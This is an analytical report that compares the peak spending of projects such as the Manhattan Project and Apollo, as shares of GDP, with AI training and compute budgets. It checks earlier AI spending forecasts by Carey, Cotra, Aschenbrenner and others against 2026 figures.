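# Spending limits of big-science projects and what they suggest about frontier AI compute budgets

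## Defining what is to be forecast

A developer trains an AI model by running a very large computation on thousands of specialized chips, adjusting the model until it does its tasks well. Larger training computations have generally produced more capable models, and the leading companies have multiplied their spending on them since 2023. Forecasters of AI progress therefore want to know the most that one AI developer, or one country, might spend on training, and whether past projects can help them estimate it.

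The usual comparisons are the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program, particle accelerators, fusion research and large telescopes, along with private undertakings such as railroads, telecom networks and chip factories. Annual spending on each reached a peak, and something kept it from rising further. A forecaster can express that peak relative to the size of the economy at the time and treat it as a rough ceiling on what funders will spend in a year. This works only to the extent that the sums being compared cover the same things, and "AI spending" can refer to sums that differ more than a thousandfold.

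### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting estimates how a new case will turn out from the outcomes of similar past cases, called the reference class. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the idea in the 1970s. They observed that planners are too optimistic because they predict from the details of their own plan and neglect how similar plans turned out. They proposed starting from the spread of outcomes in the reference class, then adjusting for what is special about the new case.

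Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher of large construction projects, made this into a procedure. The forecaster picks a class of past projects broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, works out the distribution of the outcome being forecast, and finds the new project's place in it. British transport guidance of 2004, based on his work, estimated from past rail projects that planners should add 40% to a budget for an even chance of staying within it, and 57% to cut the risk of an overrun to one in five.

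The method has much less data to draw on for AI budgets. Flyvbjerg had dozens of rail projects, each with a forecast and an outcome. Big science offers perhaps a dozen usable cases, and the relevant statistic is the maximum of the class, which is hard to estimate reliably. If twelve past projects and one new one were all drawn from the same distribution, the new one would have a one-in-thirteen probability of exceeding all the others by chance alone. That assumption is generous, since a publicly funded accelerator and a company with paying customers may not belong to the same distribution.

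### Three ways to state a project's size

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year. US GDP is now roughly $32 trillion. Dividing a project's cost by GDP makes a 1940s program comparable with a 2020s one, but there are several ways to do the division.

A hypothetical project spends $10 billion, $20 billion, $30 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion over five years, while annual GDP stays at $10 trillion. Its peak-year share, which is spending in the most expensive year divided by that year's GDP, is 0.3%. Its average share, which is total spending divided by total GDP over the five years, is 0.18%. Its cumulative cost is $90 billion, which has no natural GDP share. Dividing it by a single year's GDP gives 0.9%, three times the true peak-year share, and the error grows with the length of the project.

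Comparing a multi-year total with a single year of GDP also overstates the spending of AI companies. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, most of it for compute (computing capacity) and infrastructure. That total is 2.8% of one year of US GDP, far above the few tenths of a percent that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each reached in their peak years. But the commitments stretch over some two decades. About $448 billion of them fall before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Spread evenly from October 2026, that comes to around $105 billion a year, or 0.33% of current GDP.

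### Four sums that pass for AI spending

The smallest is the cost of one training run, the computation that produces a single model. Researchers seldom see an invoice, so they calculate it from the amount of arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this relation:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

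Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. A hypothetical run of 10²⁶ FLOP, on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at 30% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, takes about 94 million chip-hours and costs about $187 million. The cost varies considerably with utilization and price. Denain and Wu allow utilization in the main phase of training to range from 15% to 35% and the price from $1.50 to $3.00.

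Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts training cost estimates from the database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. As of July 2026, the highest estimate for a single run was in the hundreds of millions of dollars at 2023 prices, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The true record may be higher because the database covers only some models. The estimates also include only a share of the hardware's cost, based on how much of its life the run uses up. Buying the chips outright would cost far more.

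A developer's yearly compute spending is much larger, because it also pays for experiments, models that the company never releases, and inference, which means running finished models for users. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Spending also rose steeply within 2026, since the total for the whole first half was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Part of the increase reflects higher prices, because Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts, according to the company filing cited in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to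 $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Another possible measure is the cost of one data-center campus. Epoch AI estimates that a typical site with one gigawatt of power capacity takes $38 billion of up-front investment and another $0.9 billion a year to operate. The owner pays the $38 billion over the whole construction period, whereas Anthropic's compute bill, which is close to that figure, is annualized. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, and rent can differ widely from construction cost. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to deploy, including buildings and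 cooling, while cloud companies quote $6.6 million to $10.1 million to rent an equivalent rack for one year. Large customers presumably negotiate lower prices.

The largest sum is industry capital expenditure, or capex: spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The market research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies, five American and four Chinese, to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106% in a year, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. ("Hyperscaler" is the industry's word for a company that runs very large data centers.)

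This total includes spending that has nothing to do with AI. Amazon is usually the biggest spender, yet servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025 (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*). The total also leaves out data centers that the companies lease. A higher total may not buy proportionally more computation, either. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), an earlier forecast, had capex growing by 50% in 2027 while the share going to memory chips rose from 47% to 68%, which implies that spending on everything else would fall by about 9%. TrendForce attributes the memory surge partly to higher prices.

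| Quantity | Latest level | Relative to US GDP of $32 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Under 0.003% |
| One developer's yearly compute spending | About $40 billion (Anthropic, annualized); about $50 billion (OpenAI, 2026) | 0.13% to 0.16% |
| One campus of one gigawatt | $38 billion before opening | 0.12% if the owner paid it all in one year |
| Capex of nine cloud companies | $957 billion (2026) | 3.0%, though much of the spending is outside the US |

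If the record run cost $500 million, OpenAI's 2026 compute budget is 100 times as large and the nine companies' capex is about 1,900 times as large. Whether AI has already outgrown Apollo depends on which kind of spending is measured. Industry capex is several times Apollo's peak-year share, but no single developer's compute spending has reached that share.

Adding the rows together would also be wrong, because a developer's rent repays a cloud company for servers that already appear in that company's capex. National accounts can record both payments because the servers count as investment in equipment and a training run on rented servers counts as investment in research.

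### Which sum to forecast

The best quantity to forecast is the frontier training budget, which is part of the second row. This is what one leading developer spends in a year on computation to develop models, including experiments. One organization sets this budget, much as one legislature set Apollo's, and the money funds the work that advances the models.

The forecast should cover a developer's total spending on research and development compute rather than the cost of a single training run. A company can move money between experiments and final runs at will, so a limit on its funds applies to the total. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The share spent on final runs was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers,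 though both estimates have wide error bars.

Estimating current training budgets requires separating training from inference, and the evidence for doing so is thin. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between development and inference. If the same split held in 2026, its training budget would be about $25 billion, or 0.08% of US GDP. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on development compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, which puts development at 60% of the total. That share is hard to apply to 2026. Inference spending equaled 60% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and 60% of its $17.0 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would be $10.2 billion, more than the company's entire compute bill. Inference spending must have fallen relative to revenue, but it is unclear by how much, or how much was left for training.

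Industry capex still matters as an outer bound, because a developer cannot rent chips that nobody has bought. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so they can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share. In the article's simple illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and expand a third faster than the industry as a whole. They reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five, after which their growth depends on the industry's.

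### AI's share of US GDP

For a country, the relevant quantity is national investment in AI computing. National accounts don't report this separately, so Epoch AI adds three components and divides the total by GDP.

For the first piece, computers, Epoch takes the official series for private investment in computers and peripheral equipment as a share of GDP, extends the 2015–2022 trend to the present, and attributes everything above the trend to AI. The second piece, data-center construction, comes from a monthly Census Bureau survey. The third is networking equipment, which official statistics combine with telephone and office networks, so Epoch estimates it from the sales of one supplier, the switch maker Arista. Arista held 19% of the world market for data-center Ethernet switches in the third quarter of 2025. Dividing its data-center switch revenue by that share gives a world market of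 about $36 billion a year. Epoch assigns 70% of that, about $25 billion, to the United States and adds an estimate for a rival to Ethernet that Nvidia sells.

Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, reports that by this method AI infrastructure accounted for about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly $250 billion at an annual rate. All computing infrastructure accounted for about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% in 2015–2022.

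The method's weak point is its trend line. The method understates AI spending if companies are cutting back on ordinary office computers to pay for AI, and overstates it if office purchases have risen above trend. Soto and colleagues add that any such baseline becomes less reliable over time, as developments unrelated to AI cause the series to depart from its earlier trend.

Most of the gap between the 0.8% and the 3% in the table comes from differences in scope. Epoch's measure excludes building abroad, even by American companies, and capex unrelated to AI. It also covers only the first quarter of a year in which spending rose fast. The 3% divides worldwide spending by one country's GDP, whereas $1 trillion of AI capex is a little under 1% of world output.

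Imported chips cause a separate difficulty, because buying them does not raise GDP. GDP counts only what a country produces at home, so statisticians add up consumption, investment, government spending and exports and then subtract imports. When an American company buys a $100,000 server from Mexico or Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100,000, and GDP does not change. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to annualized US growth in the first quarter of 2025 before imports are subtracted, and about 0.3 points after. The subtraction is approximate, because the trade data do not separate computers for data centers from computers for households.

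The gross figure is the right one for a spending ceiling, because the buyer has to raise the money wherever the server comes from. But it overstates the demand on American workers and factories. This matters for comparisons with the Manhattan Project, which drew its labor and materials largely from the domestic economy.

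## Earlier AI forecasts that used a share of GDP as a limit

Since at least 2018, forecasters have used the Manhattan Project and Apollo to estimate limits on AI spending, and enough time has passed to check several of their forecasts. Most of the forecasts capped the cost of a single experiment or training run. Such a forecast can be too high for a single run and still too low for a developer's total budget or industry capex.

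### Carey's end date for the compute trend

In 2018 researchers at OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest AI experiments had been doubling every 3.5 months. It had risen 300,000-fold in the six years between AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford this growth.

A 3.5-month doubling time means tenfold growth in 0.97 years. Carey assumed that the price of computation falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment rises slightly more slowly than its size, by a factor of ten every 1.1 to 1.4 years on his figures. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at roughly $10 million, including preliminary experiments.

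He then assumed that a government could spend at most 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, on one experiment, because he believed that the United States had spent 1% of GDP a year on the Manhattan Project and about 0.5% on NASA during Apollo. He assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google then spent on all research and development in a year.

| Limit | Multiple of $10 million | Tenfold steps | Years from July 2018 | Date reached |
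|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, $20 billion | 2,000 | 3.3 | 3.7 to 4.6 | 2022 to early 2023 |
| Government, $200 billion | 20,000 | 4.3 | 4.9 to 6.0 | 2023 to 2024 |
| Government, with hardware 1,000 times cheaper | 20 million | 7.3 | 8.2 to 10.2 | 2026 to 2028 |

Hence his conclusion that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years.

Carey made a small arithmetic error. He subtracted the yearly fall in prices from 0.97, the number of years per tenfold increase, instead of from 1.03, the number of tenfold increases per year. With the correct figure, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years and reach the private limit after 3.5 to 4.2 years. When growth is this fast, an error in the inputs changes the end date by only a few months.

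The trend ended long before anyone ran out of money. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million to train, less than a four-thousandth of Carey's private limit. Had costs risen tenfold every 1.39 years, the largest experiment of mid-2026 would have cost about $5.6 trillion, but the highest published estimate for a single run is in the hundreds of millions of dollars. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, cites an average growth rate of 4.2-fold a year since 2010, far below the tenfold rate that Carey extrapolated.

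Carey had correctly warned that his limits were upper bounds and that the trend might stop sooner. He was also right to doubt Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for another five years. But a spending ceiling gives only the latest date at which growth must slow. It did not help predict when growth would actually slow or how much a run would cost in 2026.

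### Levin and Maas on strategic stakes

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas considered when a government might launch a crash program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in every cognitive domain. They expected this to happen once researchers had solved the main theoretical problems and more money could buy faster progress. To gauge the size of such a program, they looked to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, each of which took about 0.4% of GDP at its peak, a share equal to about $80 billion a year when they wrote.

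They contrasted these two with projects of less strategic importance:

- LIGO, an observatory for gravitational waves, cost less than $33 million a year over 19 years.
- The Human Genome Project cost about $400 million a year.
- The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year to build.
- The fusion reactor ITER was projected to cost just under $2 billion a year.
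- The International Space Station cost $11 billion to $15 billion a year.

Levin and Maas attributed the difference to geopolitical urgency, since the engineering was arguably comparable. Their comparison exaggerates the gap because it compares peak-year spending, scaled to today's economy, with unscaled multi-year averages. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts Apollo's average at $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars. That is still about 15 times the yearly cost of building the collider, which supports a weaker version of their argument, though one based on only two high-stakes cases.

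They predicted that a program one or two orders of magnitude larger than existing projects would be effectively beyond the private sector's means, which has proved wrong. Anthropic's commitments through 2030, at around $105 billion a year, exceed their $80 billion figure, though that is still slightly less than 0.4% of today's larger economy.

Levin and Maas also noted that no AI lab had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding. They took this as evidence that AGI was not yet within reach of a crash program, because large technology companies would otherwise have been investing far more. By that reasoning, the spending of 2026 is evidence that investors now think it is within reach. But the spending may equally reflect demand for products that already sell, and neither the Manhattan Project nor Apollo had revenue of that kind.

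### Cotra's cap on a training run

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed of these forecasts in her 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, and the anchors were estimates, based on brains and evolution, of how much computation it would take to train. To find out when someone could afford that much, Cotra forecast spending on the most expensive training run:

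1. The cost reaches $1 billion in 2025.
2. It then doubles about every two years, to roughly $100 billion in 2040.
3. The doubling slows, and spending levels off at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, growing with that economy at about 3% a year.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) gives Cotra's reasons. Reaching $1 billion required spending to double about every six months, which matched Cotra's understanding of the recent pace. She also thought several companies would pay a few hundred million dollars for a training run based only on promising research.

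Cotra looked at company finances to estimate spending in 2040. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019. She thought a large technology company might also borrow 10% to 50% of its market value, which would raise another $100 billion to $500 billion. She concluded that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model. The whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final training run, which left about $100 billion for that run.

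Cotra based only the final cap on past megaprojects. Cotra put the Manhattan Project at 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and Apollo at 3.6%, spread over its four peak years. These average 0.34% and 0.9% a year, so a cap of 1% for one training run is at the generous end. If the whole project still cost at least twice as much as the run, it would take at least 2% of a year's GDP, though perhaps over several years.

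The choice of US GDP as the base is also open to question, because the likely spenders are multinational companies. World output is more than three times US GDP, so using it instead would raise the cap threefold and, if spending doubles every two years, delay the date of reaching it by about three years. However, raising money across the whole world is harder than raising it within one country, which is a reason to use a lower percentage.

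Hadshar compared Cotra's numbers with forecasts from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Their later forecasts implied a doubling time of 8.4 years, compared with the 2.5 years Cotra assumed in her model. Many started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. One team cited Carey's calculation as a reason to expect low spending, since the trend would soon have exceeded the budgets of even the largest companies. This misused an upper bound, because costs could still rise quickly even if the old trend did not continue.

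Costs passed the superforecasters' figure by 2023. Cotra's forecast of a billion-dollar run by 2025 was too high, at least on published estimates. She had become more doubtful about it after technology shares fell in 2022, and her conservative forecast of $300 million looks closer. But she was forecasting the largest run of any kind, including unreleased models, which she expected to cost 2 to 8 times as much as published ones. Her original forecast could therefore still be correct if a billion-dollar run was kept secret.

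Cotra's ratio of total project cost to the cost of the final training run was too low. In 2024, OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research and development compute as on the final training runs of its released models, and that excludes salaries, which Cotra had included. The two errors partly cancel. Her figures imply a project cost of $2 billion to $10 billion in 2025, and OpenAI spent about $8 billion on development compute that year.

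Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judged that Cotra's estimates of willingness to spend and the price of computation were both close. He thought her main error was in algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same result with less computation. She had assumed gains of about 30% a year, but the actual figure was around 200%. The computation available for training grew about 3.6-fold a year. When the analyst John Crox put updated values into a later version of Cotra's model, its estimate for AGI moved to 2030.

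Alexander's assessment of spending is fair for the years up to 2025, but the two-year doubling that Cotra expected afterwards already looks slow for developers' budgets. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026. The 1% cap remains untested. If a training run cost $1 billion in 2025 and the cost doubled every two years, it would reach 1% of today's GDP, about $320 billion, around 2042.

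### Lohn and Musser on the same trend

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, returned to the trend that Carey had examined, with training compute doubling every 3.4 months. A petaFLOPS-day, the work a computer does in one day at a thousand trillion operations per second, cost about $450 at Google's cloud prices. The trend implied that a training run at the end of 2021 would take about a million petaFLOPS-days and cost $450 million.

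If the trend continued, it would pass Apollo's annual spending in October 2024 and US GDP in June 2026. If the price of computation halved every two years, it would pass GDP only slightly later, in May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend had to break within two to three years and might already have done so. It had already broken by the time GPT-3 was released, since GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days and the trend implied 20,000 for that date.

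The forecasters expected AI progress to depend less on additional computing from then on. Algorithms did improve quickly, but training computation also kept growing several-fold a year. Growth of about fourfold a year is also unsustainable in the long run, but at that rate costs would take many more years to reach any given share of GDP.

Lohn and Musser put Apollo at 2.2% of GDP a year, or about $450 billion. But their source, the Congressional Research Service, gives 2.2% as Apollo's share of federal spending in its peak year and 0.4% as its share of GDP. At 0.4%, the equivalent is about $82 billion. If costs double every 3.4 months, this 5.5-fold error moves the date when they reach the Apollo level by only about eight months. With Cotra's two-year doubling, it moves the date by nearly five years. An accurate historical share therefore matters much more now that forecasters no longer expect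 costs to grow tenfold every year.

### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the precedents to argue for higher spending. His *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* (2024) projected the cost of building the largest training cluster (a group of connected chips used to train a model). He objected to counting only the rent for the months of a training run, because a company that wants one of the world's largest clusters cannot rent it for just three months, and it also needs the chips for experiments and failed runs.

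He estimated that the cluster for GPT-4 had about 25,000 chips. At $1 per chip-hour for two to three years, the cluster would cost roughly $500 million. He then assumed that training computation would keep growing about threefold a year and that total AI investment would double every year.

| Year | Largest training cluster | Power for the cluster | World AI investment in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
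| 2024 | Billions of dollars | 0.1 gigawatts | About $150 billion |
| 2026 | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | About $500 billion |
| 2028 | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | About $2 trillion |
| 2030 | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | About $8 trillion |

The trillion-dollar figure is approximate, and Aschenbrenner called his numbers rough. A cluster with ten thousand times the computation of GPT-4's would cost $5 trillion if the price of computation stayed the same. He assumed that computation per dollar improves by 35% a year, which reduces the cost to about $450 billion over eight years. He expected new power plants to raise that cost.

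Aschenbrenner thought AI investment could reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3% of US GDP. Spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo peaked at 0.4% of GDP, which he called surprisingly small, and he also gave larger examples. Telecom companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars between 1996 and 2001, and British railway investment in the 1840s totaled about 40% of one year's GDP. China invests over 40% of its GDP every year, and the US borrowed over 60% of GDP during the Second World War.

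These comparisons show that economies can redirect very large sums, but they are weaker evidence about how much investment one technology can attract. China's figure covers every kind of investment, and the war borrowing paid for national survival. The railway total covers a decade, so the yearly share was nearer 4% of GDP.

He thought electric power was a tighter limit than willingness to spend, which is his more serious challenge to the use of spending ceilings. A 100-gigawatt cluster running all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of US electricity production.

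Spending has so far kept up with his projection. His figure of $500 billion for 2026 is too low if more than about half of the nine cloud companies' capex goes to AI. Epoch AI's cost estimate for a one-gigawatt campus falls within his range for 2026, which supports his cost per gigawatt but does not show that any developer devotes a whole campus to training one model.

He expected revenue to pay for the growth, and thought a company such as Google or Microsoft would reach an annual rate of $100 billion in AI revenue by about mid-2026. Anthropic, a much younger company, reached an annual rate of $68 billion in the third quarter.

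### How the forecasts compare with results

| Forecast | Growth rate | Largest run | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | Extrapolated tenfold growth in computation; the actual rate was about fourfold | Limits of $20 billion and $200 billion, both far above the published record | No forecast |
| Levin and Maas | No forecast | No forecast | Wrong that only states could fund a Manhattan-scale effort |
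| Cotra | Two-year doubling after 2025 looks slow for developers' budgets | $1 billion by 2025, somewhat above published estimates | Implied project budget roughly right for OpenAI in 2025 |
| Lohn and Musser | Right that the old trend would break | Right that no run would soon approach Apollo's cost | No forecast |
| Aschenbrenner | Threefold growth in computation, close to the actual rate | Forecast cluster costs, which are not run costs | About right or too low for 2026 |

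A cluster costs much more than any one run on it. If a $38 billion campus lasted four years, a three-month run using all of it would use up about $2.4 billion of its value, several times the highest published estimate for a run. By the same calculation, a run on a trillion-dollar cluster in 2030 would cost about $63 billion. Cotra's path gives less than $6 billion for that year, so the difference between cluster and run costs doesn't fully explain her disagreement with Aschenbrenner.

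Carey and Cotra applied their 1% limit to a single experiment or run. That limit still holds, because a single run costs far less than 1% of US GDP. Industry capex is about 3% of GDP, so a 1% limit on all AI investment would have failed, and a limit of 0.4%, based on the Manhattan Project, would have been too low by a factor of about seven.

### Disagreement over the Manhattan and Apollo shares

The same two projects appear in all these forecasts, with very different numbers attached.

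| Forecast | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | 1% | About 0.5% | Three years' cost over 1945 GDP; NASA's whole budget over 1966 GDP |
| Levin and Maas | 0.4% | 0.4% | Peak-year share |
| Cotra | 1.7% | 3.6% | Several years' cost over one year's GDP |
| Lohn and Musser | Not given | 2.2% | Share of federal spending, mislabeled as GDP |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.4% | 0.4% | Peak-year share |

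The estimates differ mostly because the authors divided different spending totals by different GDP figures. Carey got 1% for the Manhattan Project by dividing about $2 billion, spent over three years, by the GDP of 1945 alone. For Apollo, he used NASA's entire 1966 budget of $4.5 billion, of which Apollo received $3.0 billion. Apollo's portion was 0.37% of the $815 billion he used for GDP, which rounds to the Congressional Research Service's figure of 0.4%.

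Cotra's 3.6% for Apollo is harder to explain. The entire program cost $19.4 billion over 14 years, equal to 2.4% of 1966 GDP, so four years of it cannot have cost 3.6% of that year's GDP. She may have divided by the smaller GDP of an earlier year or included other spending.

The choice still affects current work, since Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* also bases the size of a national AI project on these two programs' peak shares of GDP. At today's GDP, 0.4% is $128 billion a year and 2.2% is $704 billion.

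## Measuring a project as a share of GDP: the Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, ran from 1942 to 1946. Apollo, the NASA program that put astronauts on the Moon, ran from 1960 to 1973. Each cost about 0.4% of GDP in its peak year. Most higher published figures, such as 1% for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for Apollo, use a longer period or a wider definition of the project.

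### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project spent $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Statista's *Monthly expenditure of the Manhattan Project from August 1942 to December 1946* (2023) gives $2.19 billion through the end of 1946, which leaves about $0.3 billion for 1946.

The Manhattan Project spent the most in 1944. Spending reached $100 million a month by the middle of that year, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and fell during 1945. If the project had spent $100 million every month of 1944, the year's total would have been $1.2 billion, or 0.53% of GDP, which was about $224 billion. The lowest plausible total is around $0.63 billion, or 0.28%, because the project spent little in 1942 and the most expensive of the next three years must have accounted for at least a third of the money. Deborah Stine,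 who compared the two programs for the Congressional Research Service, put the peak at 0.4%, which implies about $0.9 billion.

| Period | Spending | GDP over the period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942, 1943 and 1945 together | About $1.0 billion | $597 billion | 0.17% |
| 1944 | About $0.9 billion | $224 billion | 0.40% |
| 1946 | About $0.3 billion | $228 billion | 0.13% |
| All five years | $2.19 billion | $1,049 billion | 0.21% |

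Stine's report names 1946 as the peak year for Manhattan Project spending, but that can't be right given its percentages. It puts peak spending at 0.4% of GDP and 1.0% of federal outlays (money the government actually pays out), so total outlays must have been around 40% of GDP. They were that high in 1944 and 1945, but had dropped to about 25% by fiscal 1946.

Carey took his figure of 1% from Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, whom he quotes in a footnote. The figure divides three years' cost, $2 billion, by one year's GDP, which gives 0.88% before rounding. Allen and Chan correctly described it as a three-year cost, but Carey called it peak spending. Dividing the $2 billion by the combined GDP of 1943, 1944 and 1945 gives 0.31%.

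### Apollo and the rest of NASA

Apollo was the largest part of NASA's budget in the late 1960s, but NASA also paid for other crewed flights, robotic probes, satellites and aeronautics. The table below compares Apollo's costs, from *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, with Congress's appropriations for the whole agency. Federal fiscal years then ran from July to June, and the GDP figures cover the same months.

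| Fiscal year | NASA, $ billions | Apollo, $ billions | NASA, share of GDP | Apollo, share of GDP | NASA, share of federal outlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.96 | 0.001 | 0.18% | Under 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 1962 | 1.83 | 0.16 | 0.31% | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| 1963 | 3.67 | 0.62 | 0.59% | 0.10% | 2.3% |
| 1964 | 5.10 | 2.23 | 0.77% | 0.34% | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 5.25 | 2.61 | 0.74% | 0.37% | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 5.18 | 2.97 | 0.66% | 0.38% | 4.4% |
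| 1967 | 4.97 | 2.92 | 0.59% | 0.35% | 3.5% |
| 1968 | 4.59 | 2.56 | 0.51% | 0.28% | 2.7% |
| 1969 | 4.00 | 2.03 | 0.41% | 0.21% | 2.3% |

Apollo's share of GDP was therefore 0.4%, while the 0.8% figure covers all of NASA. Epoch AI correctly attributes the 0.8% to NASA, but pairs it with 0.4% for the Manhattan Project, which was a single program. Counting only Apollo gives the same share as the Manhattan Project.

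NASA's share of GDP peaked in 1964, its appropriation in 1965 and its share of federal outlays in 1966. Outlays peaked last because agencies often pay out money a year or more after Congress appropriates it. In 1966 NASA paid out $5.9 billion, according to lovemoney's *What NASA really costs the US government, and how that has changed*, though Congress had appropriated only $5.18 billion for that year. NASA's outlays that year were 0.75% of GDP.

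Apollo's share of federal outlays peaked at 2.2%, by Stine's figures, more than twice the Manhattan Project's 1.0%. The two programs took the same share of GDP, but federal spending was about 44% of GDP in 1944 and 17% in 1966. GDP is the better denominator for estimating the most an economy can support. The share of federal outlays is more useful for judging how hard a program had to compete with other public spending.

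Even simpler percentages, such as NASA's share of the federal budget, need checking. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* puts that share at 5.3% in 1965, but NASA's $5.25 billion was 4.4% of the $118 billion the government spent. CBS News' *Apollo 11* gives 6.6% for 1966, but that is a share of discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year.

The yearly Apollo series is incomplete. Using NASA's budget submissions, Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, found that the usual total of $19.4 billion leaves out nearly $1 billion of direct costs and all spending on ground facilities, salaries and overhead. His total is $25.8 billion, within 2% of what NASA reported to Congress in 1973. If the missing costs were spread evenly across the years, Apollo's peak-year share of GDP would be about 0.5%. But NASA had to build its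 launch sites and test centers early, so the costs probably weren't spread evenly, and the correction for 1966 may be smaller.

Dreier also found entries for money that was apparently never spent. The series includes orbital, biomedical and high-speed reentry tests in 1962, which he traced to a budget request. American Spacecraft's *Appendix H* lists these at $108 million, two-thirds of Apollo's supposed spending that year. The error hardly affects peak spending but makes the program seem to have started earlier than it did.

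A larger problem is that the same series gives NASA's whole budget in 1966 as $4.5 billion, which according to Dreier covers only the agency's research and development account. Stine and Carey both used this figure. It makes Carey's share for NASA, about 0.5%, lower than any in the table for that year, but it does not affect Stine's share for Apollo.

### Rules for computing a share

The spending and the GDP have to cover the same period. Hutcheson (2010), in *The Chip Insider*, asked whether a new chipmaking technology had cost more than the Manhattan Project. He treated the project's $2 billion as money spent in 1940, when GDP was about $103 billion, and got an equivalent of $281 billion in 2010. Using the GDP of 1944 instead gives about $129 billion. American GDP more than doubled between 1940 and 1944, so using the wrong year more than doubled the estimate.

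An estimate should also state which activities it counts. The Manhattan Project's $2 billion excludes the B-29, the bomber that carried the atomic bombs. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, multiplies the price of one B-29 by the number built and gets about $2.5 billion, not counting development costs. Including the whole fleet would more than double the project's cost. Leaving it out is reasonable, since nearly all B-29s carried conventional bombs. A forecaster who does so should likewise exclude from AI spending any data centers that mostly serve other purposes.

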